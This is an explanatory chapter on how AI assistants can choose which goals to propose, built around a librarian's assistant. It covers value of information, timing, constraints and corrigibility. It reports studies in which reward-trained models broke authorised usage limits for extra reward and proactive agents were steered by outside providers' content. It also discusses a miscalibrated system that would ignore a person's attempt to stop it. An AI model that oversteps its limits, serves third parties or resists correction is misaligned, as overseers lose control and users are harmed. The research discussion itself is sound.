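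If the desire matches the purpose, the same states satisfy both. The robot can then invent goals in a kitchen its owner has never seen and still do what she wants. Ruth's learned utility serves as a learned desire. Keeping the main library open late on Thursdays and sending a book van to an outlying village are different goals that could both help satisfy it.

The framework leaves hard problems open, including how to make the desire match the purpose and how to choose between conflicting desires, such as sorting fruit and recharging. It is still useful for a system that proposes goals, because curiosity can generate candidate goals and a model of what people want can select among them. Ruth's assistant should explore inside its outcome model, since it can't practise on her readers.

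### Ranking the candidates

The assistant can use its outcome model and the learned utility function to rank the candidate goals by expected utility. It should include doing nothing as a candidate with a utility of 0, so that it only proposes goals with positive expected utility.

A longer list is more likely to include a good goal, but also more likely to have a bad goal rank first by mistake. Suppose the assistant generates 100 candidates that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will typically be about 1.25, which would put a worthless goal ahead of evening opening. Before the assistant proposes the top goal from a long list, it should forecast the top few again using new evidence, such as results from other libraries.

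The system also needs a decision rule, because Ruth's weights are still uncertain. It assigns probability 0.75 to the weights (1, −1), under which overtime matters a lot, and 0.25 to (1, −0.2). The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Evening opening | Email campaign | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 0.80 | 0.60 | Evening opening |
| Highest expected utility under the less favourable weights | 0.2 | 0.5 | Email campaign |
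| Smallest possible loss from having chosen the wrong goal | 0.3 | 1.7 | Evening opening |
| Best result if everything goes wrong | −3 | −0.5 | Neither |

The second row is the usual worst-case rule. An advantage is that it doesn't use the probability of 0.75, which depends on how reliably the assistant assumes Ruth answers. But as with the smallest-loss rule, one far-fetched possibility can determine the choice. If the assistant added the weights (1, −5) to its list, the campaign's worst case would fall to −1.5 and evening opening's would fall much further, so doing nothing would be the best option under this rule, however improbable those weights were.

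The rule in the last row applies the same caution to both outcomes and weights. Almost any goal can fail after some effort, so an assistant that followed it would hardly ever propose anything.

Expected utility is a suitable rule for deciding whether to propose evening opening, because Ruth can go back to the old hours after a bad month, and the gains should outweigh the losses over many such proposals. A worst-case rule makes more sense for a goal she couldn't reverse, such as giving up the lease on a branch, especially when the probabilities are little better than guesses.

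### What an answer is worth

The assistant could also ask Ruth another question before it proposes anything. Suppose her answer would reveal her weights for certain. If they were (1, −1), the assistant would switch to the email campaign and gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If they were (1, −0.2), it would still propose evening opening and gain nothing. Knowing her weights is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.22. One unit of utility equals 100 extra visits, so the assistant should ask only if the question would bother Ruth less than losing 22 visits.

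Real answers are worth less than certainty, because Ruth sometimes picks the outcome she likes less. Suppose the assistant asks her to compare a month with 400 extra visits and 50 hours of overtime with a month that has 100 extra visits and no overtime. She would choose the quieter month with probability 0.88 under the first weights and 0.12 under the second. If she does, the assistant switches to the campaign, which gains 0.3 if the first weights are right and loses 2.6 − 0.9 = 1.7 if the second are. The question is worth

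0.75 × 0.88 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.12 × 1.7 ≈ 0.15.

A new question only as revealing as the one about March and May would be worth about 0.04, or four visits, which might not justify the interruption.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to assistants that converse in ordinary language. Its program, REVOIR, has a language model list several guesses at what the user wants and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. The program then drafts a few questions, simulates the user's answers to each, and estimates how valuable its next action would be after hearing them. It subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer, and asks a question only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

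Some uncertainty about what the user wants makes no difference to what the system should do, but many earlier methods keep asking questions until uncertainty is low enough. With GPT-5.4-mini on a set of ambiguous questions, two methods that tried to reduce uncertainty whether or not it affected the decision were nearly as accurate as REVOIR, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

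In a second test, a simulated household assistant prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 51.5% of the preferences of one group of simulated users and 49.5% of another's. An assistant that always asked satisfied about as many but needed eleven times as many questions. An assistant that the test's developers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44%. When the researchers also gave REVOIR the first group's preferences as examples, it satisfied 58.8% for that group and 56.0% for the other, so some of this larger lead came from the examples rather than from better questions.

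The program also asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers afterwards, and relied on the corrections instead. The other methods needed more clarification in total. Ruth's assistant can do the same as the program. It may as well draft a rota and let her correct it, since changes are easy. A question is worth more before an email goes to 2,000 people, because she can't recall the email once it's sent.

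REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. In the library example, the two sets of weights were equally probable before Ruth had answered anything, and evening opening was well ahead. Neither possible answer about March and May would have changed the proposal, so a one-step calculation would have given the question no value, and the assistant would never have asked it. Yet her answer brought the decision close enough that a second question could change the proposal.

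Language models played the users in both tests. Every conversation also began with a request, so REVOIR inferred what the user meant by a goal they already had. An assistant that proposes goals can use the same calculation, but it has to consider a much wider range of things the person might want.

### Proposals that are hard to judge

A proposal is partly a question, because Ruth's response to it is evidence about her. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study how to choose proposals with this in mind. They add that a person may refuse a good proposal because it takes too much effort to judge. A programmer might reject a large rewrite that would improve the code because checking it would take all day, and accept a small patch instead.

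Their model, ProSE, gives the probability that a person accepts a proposal as

P(accept) = σ(κ × (ΔV − ρ × g(d))).

σ is the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry. ΔV is how much better the proposed state is for the person than the present one, and d is the distance between the two states. The function g converts distance into the effort of judging, ρ sets how much that effort counts against the proposal, and κ sets how decisively the person responds. When the gain balances the effort, the person accepts half the time. The formula comes from a theory of bounded rationality in which people depart from a default response only as far as the benefit justifies the extra thought. Zhu and colleagues assume that the default favours refusal more strongly as the proposed change gets bigger.

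Suppose the assistant proposes an overhaul of the staff rota. It would improve matters for Ruth by 3 units, but it is 3 steps away from the present rota. With κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d², the probability that she accepts is σ(3 − 0.5 × 9) = σ(−1.5), or 18%. The probability would also be 18% if she could judge the overhaul without effort and it made things worse by 1.5 units. Her refusal is equally likely in both cases, so it is no evidence about which is true.

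A smaller version of the overhaul can distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose the assistant next proposes a third of the changes, and the gain or loss shrinks in proportion. If she refused the overhaul because of the effort, she accepts the smaller version with probability σ(1 − 0.5) = 62%. If she dislikes the changes themselves, she accepts with probability σ(−0.5) = 38%. An assistant that treated every refusal as dislike would never try the smaller version.

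#### Why a likely refusal can teach the most

Zhu and colleagues also calculate which proposals are most informative about ρ, the person's difficulty with large changes. They use Fisher information, which is higher when a small change in ρ would noticeably alter the pattern of answers. In their illustration, the gain equals the distance and the other settings are the same as in the rota example.

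| Distance of the proposal | Probability of acceptance | Information about ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5 |

Proposals close to the present state reveal little because anyone can judge them. Very distant ones also reveal little because nearly everyone refuses them. The most informative proposal is just past distance 3, where the acceptance rate is about 17%. The answer is least predictable at distance 2, but effort counts for much more at distance 3, and this outweighs the more predictable answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal is always more likely to be refused than accepted, provided that the effort of judging eventually outgrows the gain as proposals become more distant.

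The proof concerns only information about ρ, with everything else about the person held fixed, so it doesn't imply that refusals are the best way to learn what Ruth values. ProSE also assumes that a refused proposal uses up a turn and changes nothing else, but Ruth might start to ignore an assistant whose proposals she turns down four times out of five.

#### Planning two proposals ahead

To use such information, the assistant must consider what it would propose next after each possible response. Zhu and colleagues built a planner that looks two proposals ahead and updates its beliefs about the user after each imagined response. They tested it on small networks of possible states, with 200 simulated users in each condition.

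In one task, all users could make some progress along a shared path before it split into four branches, and each user wanted to reach the end of one branch. The planner had five proposals to get them there. When distant proposals were hard to judge, a planner that learned about each user and planned ahead succeeded with 51.5% of users. One that learned but looked only one step ahead succeeded with 21.5%, and one that always proposed the most valuable state never succeeded, because users kept refusing. A planner that knew each user's preferences and limits from the start reached 99%. When users could judge distant proposals more easily, planning ahead gave no advantage over the simpler methods.

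A second task tested whether the benefit came from looking ahead or from expecting to learn. The planner could propose one of two goals immediately, or first propose a small step towards one of them and see how the user responded. It proposed the small step every time and reached the preferred goal with 81.5% of users. Another planner also looked two steps ahead but didn't account for what it would learn from the first response. It never proposed the small step and reached the preferred goal with 55.5% of users, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The average value to users was only slightly higher with the first planner (4.73, compared with 4.54), because the wrong goal was worth 4 and the right one 5. Learning about a person helps much more when the wrong goal would do real harm.

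The simulated users answered according to the same formula the planner assumed. Real people might refuse for reasons not in the formula, such as a bad mood or a distrust of computers. Distance is also hard to define for a library, since Ruth might find a small change to the children's section harder to judge than a large change to the opening hours.

### When to stay silent

Even a good goal can arrive at a bad moment. Nathani and colleagues credit Eric Horvitz with the principle, from 1999, that a system should decide whether to intervene based on its confidence and the cost of a mistake. Suppose Ruth gains 0.8 from a welcome proposal and loses 0.2 in broken concentration from an unwelcome one. If p is the probability that she will welcome it, speaking up pays when

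p × 0.8 > (1 − p) × 0.2, so p > 0.2.

During a budget meeting, an unwelcome proposal might lower her utility by 2.4, and then p would have to exceed 0.75. Whether a goal is worth proposing can therefore depend on when the system proposes it, even if the goal's learned utility stays the same.

The assistant can also wait for a better moment. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an assistant to share some slides once the slides are approved. A later discussion of revisions is relevant to the slides, but it would be too early to share them then. The paper's program, Pro-Memory, keeps a list of unfinished intentions. Whenever something new happens, it decides whether to act on one, look for a missing fact or wait. It removes a one-off intention after acting on it, so it doesn't share the slides twice.

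An assistant that stays silent can miss chances to help, so developers have to count missed opportunities as well as false alarms. On one benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pro-Memory had a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 25%, compared with 22.5% and 57% for the same model without a memory. On a benchmark of more open-ended help, it missed only 6% of opportunities, compared with 88% without a memory, but it still interrupted far too often, with a false-alarm rate of 39%.

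#### How often assistants get it right

Nathani and colleagues tested an assistant on the whole sequence, from noticing a need to meeting it. They used a language model to draft 143 scenarios on a simulated phone and checked each one themselves. A language model also played the phone's owner, moving from screen to screen as a person would. The assistant could watch and read, but could not change anything on the phone until the owner accepted a proposal. Each scenario had a set of expected actions that counted as success. The table gives averages over four runs.

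| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.5% | 71.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.0% | 58.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash completed the same share of scenarios, but Claude interrupted less often. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals as Claude and completed fewer scenarios. Gemma also made few proposals, but the owner rejected or ignored most of them, so a low proposal rate doesn't by itself show that a model chooses goals well. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to what assistants can do now.

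Bad timing was often the reason the owner didn't accept a proposal straight away. The owner ignored 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of Gemma's and went to look for more information first. For example, the owner might have seen only the start of a new email when the assistant, which had read all of it, proposed to schedule a meeting. The owner would have been more likely to accept if the assistant had waited until they had read the email. Ruth's assistant could likewise hold back a proposal about evening opening until she has seen the visitor figures behind it.

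The benchmark measures how well an assistant finds a goal that is already built into the scenario, so an assistant that proposed something better would get no credit. The simulated owner also had instructions to reject vague proposals, whereas some real people accept almost anything.

#### Learning how much to suggest

People differ in how many suggestions they want, so an assistant has to learn each person's preference. For *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 people with different personalities going about their day at home. Every two and a half minutes, an assistant could recommend something or say nothing. A language model then scored it out of 4, with one point each for content, frequency, timing, and manner and safety. Kim and colleagues based these criteria partly on a survey of 353 people.

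The assistant drafted two options each time, one of which could be silence, and the simulated person's scores showed which was better. Each night the researchers trained it to favour the better options. Over two weeks, its average score rose from about 2.2 to 3.3, and its recommendations fell from about 24 an hour, one at every opportunity, to about 6. The share of recommendations scoring 3 or more rose from 51% to 72%. A version that could read its past scores but had no further training did worse.

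The improvement was uneven across users. The assistant scored about 3.8 with someone who liked creative prompts at regular times of day, but only about 2.5 with someone who wanted analytical material between 6 and 9 in the morning and something more reflective after 9 at night. Few people outside a simulation would tolerate even six suggestions an hour. Human reviewers judged about 91% of the simulated ratings reasonable, but the ratings were immediate, so they are not evidence of how the recommendations turned out.

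An assistant that learns only from real users' reactions can end up silent, because every dismissal trains it to speak less. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in Coco, an assistant that watches a computer screen. Coco looks back over the day for moments when it said nothing and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation many times or asked an AI for help. It treats each as a likely missed opportunity and adjusts its instructions accordingly. These are guesses about what the user wanted, which later reactions can correct.

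Ten people used Coco for a week during their normal work. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a correct intervention, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a miss. They combined these into an F1 score, which is high only if both false alarms and misses are rare. The score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six of the ten people received no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six received some later.

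One of the researchers also examined the instructions Coco had written for itself while working with that researcher. On the second day, Coco treated any visible "TODO" as a sign that help was welcome. By the fifth day, it offered help only when the user was filling in a "TODO" and stayed silent when the user was scrolling through the document to check it.

This is better evidence than a simulation, but the study had only ten participants and no comparison group using an assistant without the training. The score probably also undercounts the misses, since people may want help without asking for it. A thumbs-up on a suggestion is immediate feedback, so the study measured whether people welcomed the help but did not measure whether it improved their work.

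Users can instead decide the timing themselves. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people a writing tool to use for a week. Users could create AI partners and set each one's role and when it should intervene. The tool monitored the text as they wrote and activated the relevant partners. Zhang and colleagues wanted to support activities such as finding ideas and revising, whereas most existing tools only complete sentences.

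Ruth could use the same approach by telling her assistant to save its proposals for Monday mornings. The assistant would no longer need to guess when she is free, but it would still have to decide which goals to propose.

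## Checking each proposed goal against constraints before acting

Suppose the council that funds Ruth's library limits staff overtime to 20 hours a month. Evening opening still has the highest expected utility on the assistant's list, 0.80, but it needs 30 hours of overtime. The email campaign has an expected utility of 0.60 and needs 5 hours. The limit excludes evening opening, so the assistant should propose the campaign.

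The council's limit is an alignment constraint, a condition that a goal must meet however high its learned utility. Data protection law and a rule that Ruth must approve any spending are also alignment constraints. The assistant still needs its learned weight on overtime, because the council allows both 5 and 15 hours, and Ruth prefers 5.

### Limits and penalties

A developer could instead subtract a penalty from the score of any goal that breaks the limit. A penalty of 0.30 would lower the score for evening opening to 0.50, and the campaign would rank first. With any penalty below 0.20, evening opening would still rank first, and the assistant would propose it even though it breaks the limit.

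A penalty that works today can also fail after an update. Suppose the outcome model's estimate of the chance that people come in the evening rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The expected utility of evening opening then rises to 1.20, and the penalty has to exceed 0.60 to have any effect, even though the council's limit hasn't changed.

Charging a price for every hour of overtime can fail at any price. Suppose Ruth can hold a book fair of either size:

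| Plan | Overtime | Value of the extra visits |
|---|---|---|
| No fair | 0 hours | 0 |
| Small fair | 20 hours | 1 |
| Large fair | 40 hours | 4 |

The small fair is the best plan within the limit, but no penalty on hours would make it score highest. If the penalty is below 1 per 10 hours, the large fair scores highest, and if it is above 1 per 10 hours, holding no fair does.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same result for a simple mathematical problem and argue that developers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In one of their tests, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusted the penalty during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings.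 It reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked.

They also object that penalties weaken accountability. If someone raises the overtime limit from 20 hours to 25, anyone can see the change and object. Lowering a penalty has a similar effect but looks like routine tuning. Penalties are still suitable for preferences without a clear threshold, such as Ruth's dislike of the first 20 hours of overtime.

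### Learning what counts as a breach

When a constraint is easy to measure, such as a limit on overtime, and the list of goals is short, the assistant can cross out the goals that break it. But whether a newsletter would offend readers is a matter of judgement, so the assistant has to learn that from people.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a separate model for this purpose. Crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The other judgements trained a cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. The researchers then trained the chatbot to maximise

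average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ is a penalty that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to a set of test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the chatbot as more helpful. The constraint was not the only cause of the improvement, because each round added new human judgements and the later rounds added questions designed to provoke harmful answers. In a comparison after a single round, all seven fixed penalties the researchers tried balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well than the adjustable one.

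Asking about helpfulness and harm separately also made the judgements more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. Ruth's assistant should therefore ask separately whether a newsletter is acceptable and whether it would bring people in.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit, but this was hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. An average can hide serious breaches. If a plan needs 10 hours of overtime a month for nine months and 100 hours in the tenth, the monthly average is 19 hours, which is within the council's 20-hour limit, but staff work five times the limit in the tenth month.

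*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full range of a system's harm scores with that of a reference system. Ideally, the new system's scores would be no higher than the reference's for typical responses, the worst 10% and the worst 1%. Training encourages this but doesn't guarantee it, because the formula adds up the improvements without subtracting the places where scores got worse. The resulting chatbots were less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful.

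Other recent methods change where the constraint applies:

- *Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets a constraint for each example rather than for the average. For instance, a model must give every unsafe request at least a certain probability of refusal.
- *MultiRisk* (2025) enforces several limits at once by setting a threshold on a score for each. In a test with three limits, it gave up less helpfulness than an earlier method called Learn-then-Test.
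- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model is producing an answer.

Each goal Ruth's assistant proposes must satisfy the constraint, since the council won't accept an illegal month just because the other months were legal.

### When a breach is only possible

Evening opening was certain to break the limit, but most goals only might. A children's festival could need 15 hours of overtime if everyone is well and 25 if someone is ill. A constraint that allowed no chance of a breach would exclude nearly everything, so somebody has to choose a permitted probability δ:

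P(breach | goal) ≤ δ

Even with a small δ, the risk of a breach accumulates over many goals. If the assistant carries out 50 goals a year and each has an independent 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Keeping the yearly chance to 1% would require a δ of about 0.02% for each goal.

Tests can show that a plan is very unlikely to break a limit only if there are enough of them. Suppose the assistant runs 300 independent trials of a plan and none breaks the limit. If the true probability of a breach were 1%, the chance of seeing no breaches would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The assistant can therefore be 95% confident that the probability is below about 1%. A single breach would raise this upper bound to about 1.6%. With no breaches, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the probability is below 0.02% takes about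 15,000 trials without a breach.

Three hundred real months would take 25 years, so most of the trials have to be simulations. The bound then applies to the outcome model, so it is only as reliable as that model. If the model assumes that staff fall ill independently, it will miss a winter in which half of them catch flu at the same time.

The assistant needs to run fresh trials on the goal it finally chooses, as it does for utility forecasts when the list of goals is long. If 100 goals each have a 1% chance of a breach in each trial, about five of them would get through 300 trials without one by luck.

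Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build this precaution into training. They divide the data in two and use one part to train a chatbot under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit. They then use the other part to calculate an upper bound on the average cost:

upper bound = average + t × standard deviation / √n

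Here n is the number of test cases and t depends on the confidence required. Suppose a plan needs an average of 18 hours of overtime a month over 25 simulated months, with a standard deviation of 6. At 95% confidence, the bound is 18 + 1.71 × 6/5 = 20.05, so the plan fails even though its average is below the limit of 20. If 100 months gave the same average and spread, the bound would be 19.0 and the plan would pass. A plan can therefore fail because it had too few test cases. In that case the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot. The guarantee covers only the average overtime, so a plan that passes could still exceed the limit in many months.

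### What a statistical guarantee covers

Developers can also apply a guarantee to the examples a system learns from. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, worked with recordings of simulated robots, each of which had a budget for unsafe behaviour such as speeding. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a program on comparisons of short clips, each labelled only with which of the two is safer.
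2. Use the program to score every recording.
3. Draw 200 recordings at random, find out whether each went over budget, and use the answers to set a threshold on the score.
4. Train a robot to imitate the recordings above the threshold.

With the main settings, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the recordings are unsafe. If the evidence doesn't support any threshold, the procedure certifies none.

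This guarantee is weaker than saying that 90% of certificates are correct. For one robot, the researchers repeated the random draw many times, and the procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws. All of those certificates were wrong, but the guarantee still held because they were so rare. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting each certificate together with how often the procedure would issue one.

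The guarantee also applies to the recordings, not to the robot that learns from them. In one selection of recordings for a swimming robot, only 14.5% were unsafe, but the robot trained on them had an average safety-violation score of 59, against a limit of 20. Even when the researchers used only safe recordings, the trained robots exceeded the limit on three of 20 tasks. Robots trained with the full procedure stayed within the limit on average on 12 of 15 tasks, although the procedure could certify the data for only four. Across all 15 tasks, the researchers estimated a 22% chance of exceeding the limit in any one episode, compared with 63% for robots that imitated every recording.

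The proof assumes that the 200 recordings are a random sample and that their labels are correct. The labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the main results don't show what happens when people label recordings incorrectly. If Ruth's assistant learned to write rotas from a certified set of old rotas, it would still have to count the overtime in each new one.

### Whether training teaches respect for limits

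An assistant might learn to stay within its authority if its training penalised breaches. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested this on tasks that rewarded rule-breaking. In one, a language model had to complete computing jobs and was authorised to call an outside service a limited number of times. The instructions stated the limit, and the model could always finish the basic task within it, but extra calls got more work done and so earned more reward.

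Shen trained one version on the task reward alone. Another lost 1 point if it broke a rule at any time during the task. The table shows results from 48 attempts per version at each permission level.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the task without a breach | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke the rule at some point | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the strict limit (0–1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
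| Work done with wider permission (0–1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward taught the model to exceed its authority despite clear instructions. A developer who looked only at the amount of work would have rated this version best. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, a model trained for longer broke the limit for profit in 97.9% of attempts.

The penalty worked well, and it seems to have taught the model to respect the limit rather than to avoid outside calls altogether. When Shen widened the permission, the model usually used it (last row of the table). In theory, the penalty has to be larger than the gap between the best reward for breaking the rule and the best reward for keeping it. The 0.20 difference between evening opening and the campaign is the same kind of gap. Shen designed the tasks so that the gap was known, but Ruth's assistant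 would have to estimate it for every new goal.

Some of the good behaviour carried over to new kinds of tasks. When the rules for approval changed partway through a task, the model finished 89.1% of tasks without a breach after penalty training, compared with 53.1% after task training alone. In another transfer test, the rate of profitable breaches fell only from 45.2% to 27.4%. When a model had already learned to break rules, penalty training removed only part of the habit. The main experiments used one small model with 4 billion parameters, and software could detect every breach, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

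Training can therefore make breaches less common, but the assistant still needs a separate check before it acts. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish between encouraging compliance through training and enforcing it with a program that can reject or repair what a model proposes. For example, the program could cut evening opening by a third so that it needs exactly 20 hours. If the benefits also shrank by a third, its expected utility would be about 0.53, so the assistant would still propose the campaign.

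### Goals outside the situations people had in mind

Suppose Ruth once told the assistant to choose events that bring in the most visitors. She was thinking of talks, film nights and book sales, all quiet events. The assistant is now considering an outdoor concert, which would bring 600 extra visits and a lot of noise. The concert fits her instruction, but she gave it without noise in mind.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a system treat a stated objective as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. An objective that ignores noise would have worked equally well for quiet events whether or not Ruth minds noise, so her instruction provides no evidence either way. The assistant should keep both possibilities open:

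| Event | Utility if she doesn't mind noise | Utility if she does | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor concert | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Book sale | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The concert has the higher average, but a cautious planner could apply the worst-case rule and choose the book sale. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes this approach and an alternative that compares each option with a familiar baseline. Early experiments suggested that inverse reward design can reduce harmful side effects.

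Like the tests of the learned utility, the method works only if the assistant's features include noise. It can also make an assistant too cautious, because almost every new goal has some unfamiliar feature. Asking Ruth about the noise is therefore better than always choosing the book sale. Likewise, the council may have written its overtime limit with ordinary months in mind, so the assistant shouldn't assume the limit covers everything that could go wrong at a festival.

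### Why an assistant would wait for approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a reason for an AI system to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the assistant is considering moving story hour to Saturdays, and it assigns probability 0.7 to the move having a utility of 2 for Ruth and probability 0.3 to it having a utility of −3.

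| What the assistant does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Moves story hour without asking | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) = 0.5 |
| Drops the idea | 0 |
| Asks Ruth, who knows which is true | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 |

Asking is best because Ruth will refuse the move in exactly the cases where it would do harm. An assistant designed to maximise her utility therefore has a reason to defer to her, as long as it is uncertain what her utility is.

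If Ruth gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 1.4 − 2.3e, so the assistant gains by asking only if e is below about 0.39. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that whether a system defers depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the person's. If the assistant were certain that the utility was 2, any chance of a mistaken refusal would make asking worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

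Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a programming error can remove this uncertainty. Suppose the assistant's list of possible utility functions leaves out the Saturday readers who want quiet, so the assistant is certain that the move has a utility of 2. If Ruth refuses, it will conclude that she has made a mistake. The assistant therefore loses its incentive to obey when she most needs to stop it, because it is wrong and doesn't know it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement about whether this dependence on the system's beliefs is desirable. A system that can see that someone has pressed the wrong button might do better by ignoring the press, but a system with a faulty prior would also ignore people because it believed they were mistaken.

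Carey suggests making obedience depend on something simpler, such as one small module that developers can verify. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate objectives in a strict order, so that the system uses its task reward only to choose among actions that satisfy the safety objectives. It also proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class.

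Ruth's assistant is safest if the software that sends emails and changes rotas refuses any action without her recorded approval. The assistant can still use its uncertainty about her utility to decide what else to ask her, but its calculations should not determine whether it needs her approval. Ruth can still make the wrong decision, particularly when a proposal is hard to judge, so the assistant should show her the forecast, the relevant limits and anything it is unsure about.

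### Whom a goal serves

A goal can meet every constraint and still serve the interests of someone other than the user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found in tests with simulated users that content from outside providers can lead proactive agents to promote those providers' aims. Ruth's approval gives limited protection against this, because she bases it partly on the assistant's description of the goal.

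Suppose a publisher emails the library about a reading app and predicts 300 extra visits a month. The app would need 10 hours of overtime. Under the assistant's current probabilities for Ruth's weights, this overtime lowers utility by an average of 0.8, so the app's expected utility is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, higher than that of any other goal. But if figures from libraries that already use the app suggest only 50 extra visits, its expected utility is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

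The assistant should therefore record where each goal and forecast came from and who would profit. It should recalculate the goal's score without the profiting party's claims and compare the goal with alternatives that party did not suggest. If a goal ranks first only because of its seller's claims, the assistant should drop it or find independent evidence. It should not exclude a goal just because someone else benefits, since a printer also profits from posters for the book sale.

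### When the constraint is wrong or incomplete

A limit that is too strict excludes good goals without anyone noticing. If the council meant 20 hours per person but the assistant applies the limit to the whole staff, it will never propose evening opening, and Ruth won't know that it was an option. The assistant can tell her the best goal that each limit excluded and how much more utility it offered than the best allowed goal, which here is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, or about 20 extra visits. She can then ask the council to clarify or change the rule. The assistant should not relax the limit on its own, however large the difference.

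An assistant searching for high utility may find plans that an incomplete limit fails to rule out. For example, a rule that counts only paid overtime will allow a plan that relies on exhausted volunteers. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It could learn to treat pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decision every time. But if developers then used it in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, it could drive into pedestrians. The system satisfied the formal rule throughout, but the rule did not capture what its designers meant. So the assistant shouldn't treat a goal as acceptable merely because it breaks no written limit.

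Measurements can also be wrong. If staff stop recording their extra hours, every plan will appear to be within the limit, and more statistical testing won't reveal the problem.

Sometimes no goal meets all the constraints. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues assume that returning no solution is safe, and for a chatbot the developer can usually keep the old version. But in a library, doing nothing can itself break a rule, such as a legal duty to inspect the lift. The assistant then has to tell Ruth which rules conflict and let her, or whoever set them, decide.

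### The order of the checks

1. **Confirm the limits.** The assistant lists the laws, budgets and permissions that apply, with who set each one and when. It asks about any that are unclear or out of date.
2. **Check where the goal came from.** It removes forecasts that rest on the claims of anyone who would profit, and replaces them with independent evidence. This comes early because the later checks use the same forecasts.
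3. **Exclude certain breaches.** It does this before comparing utilities, so that a high score cannot save a forbidden goal. It may try a smaller version that meets the limit.
4. **Estimate possible breaches.** It compares the upper bound on the probability of a breach with the permitted probability. If there is too little evidence, the goal fails until more is available.
5. **Look for unfamiliar features.** If the goal involves something that neither the limits nor the tests of the learned utility covered, it asks Ruth about that feature.
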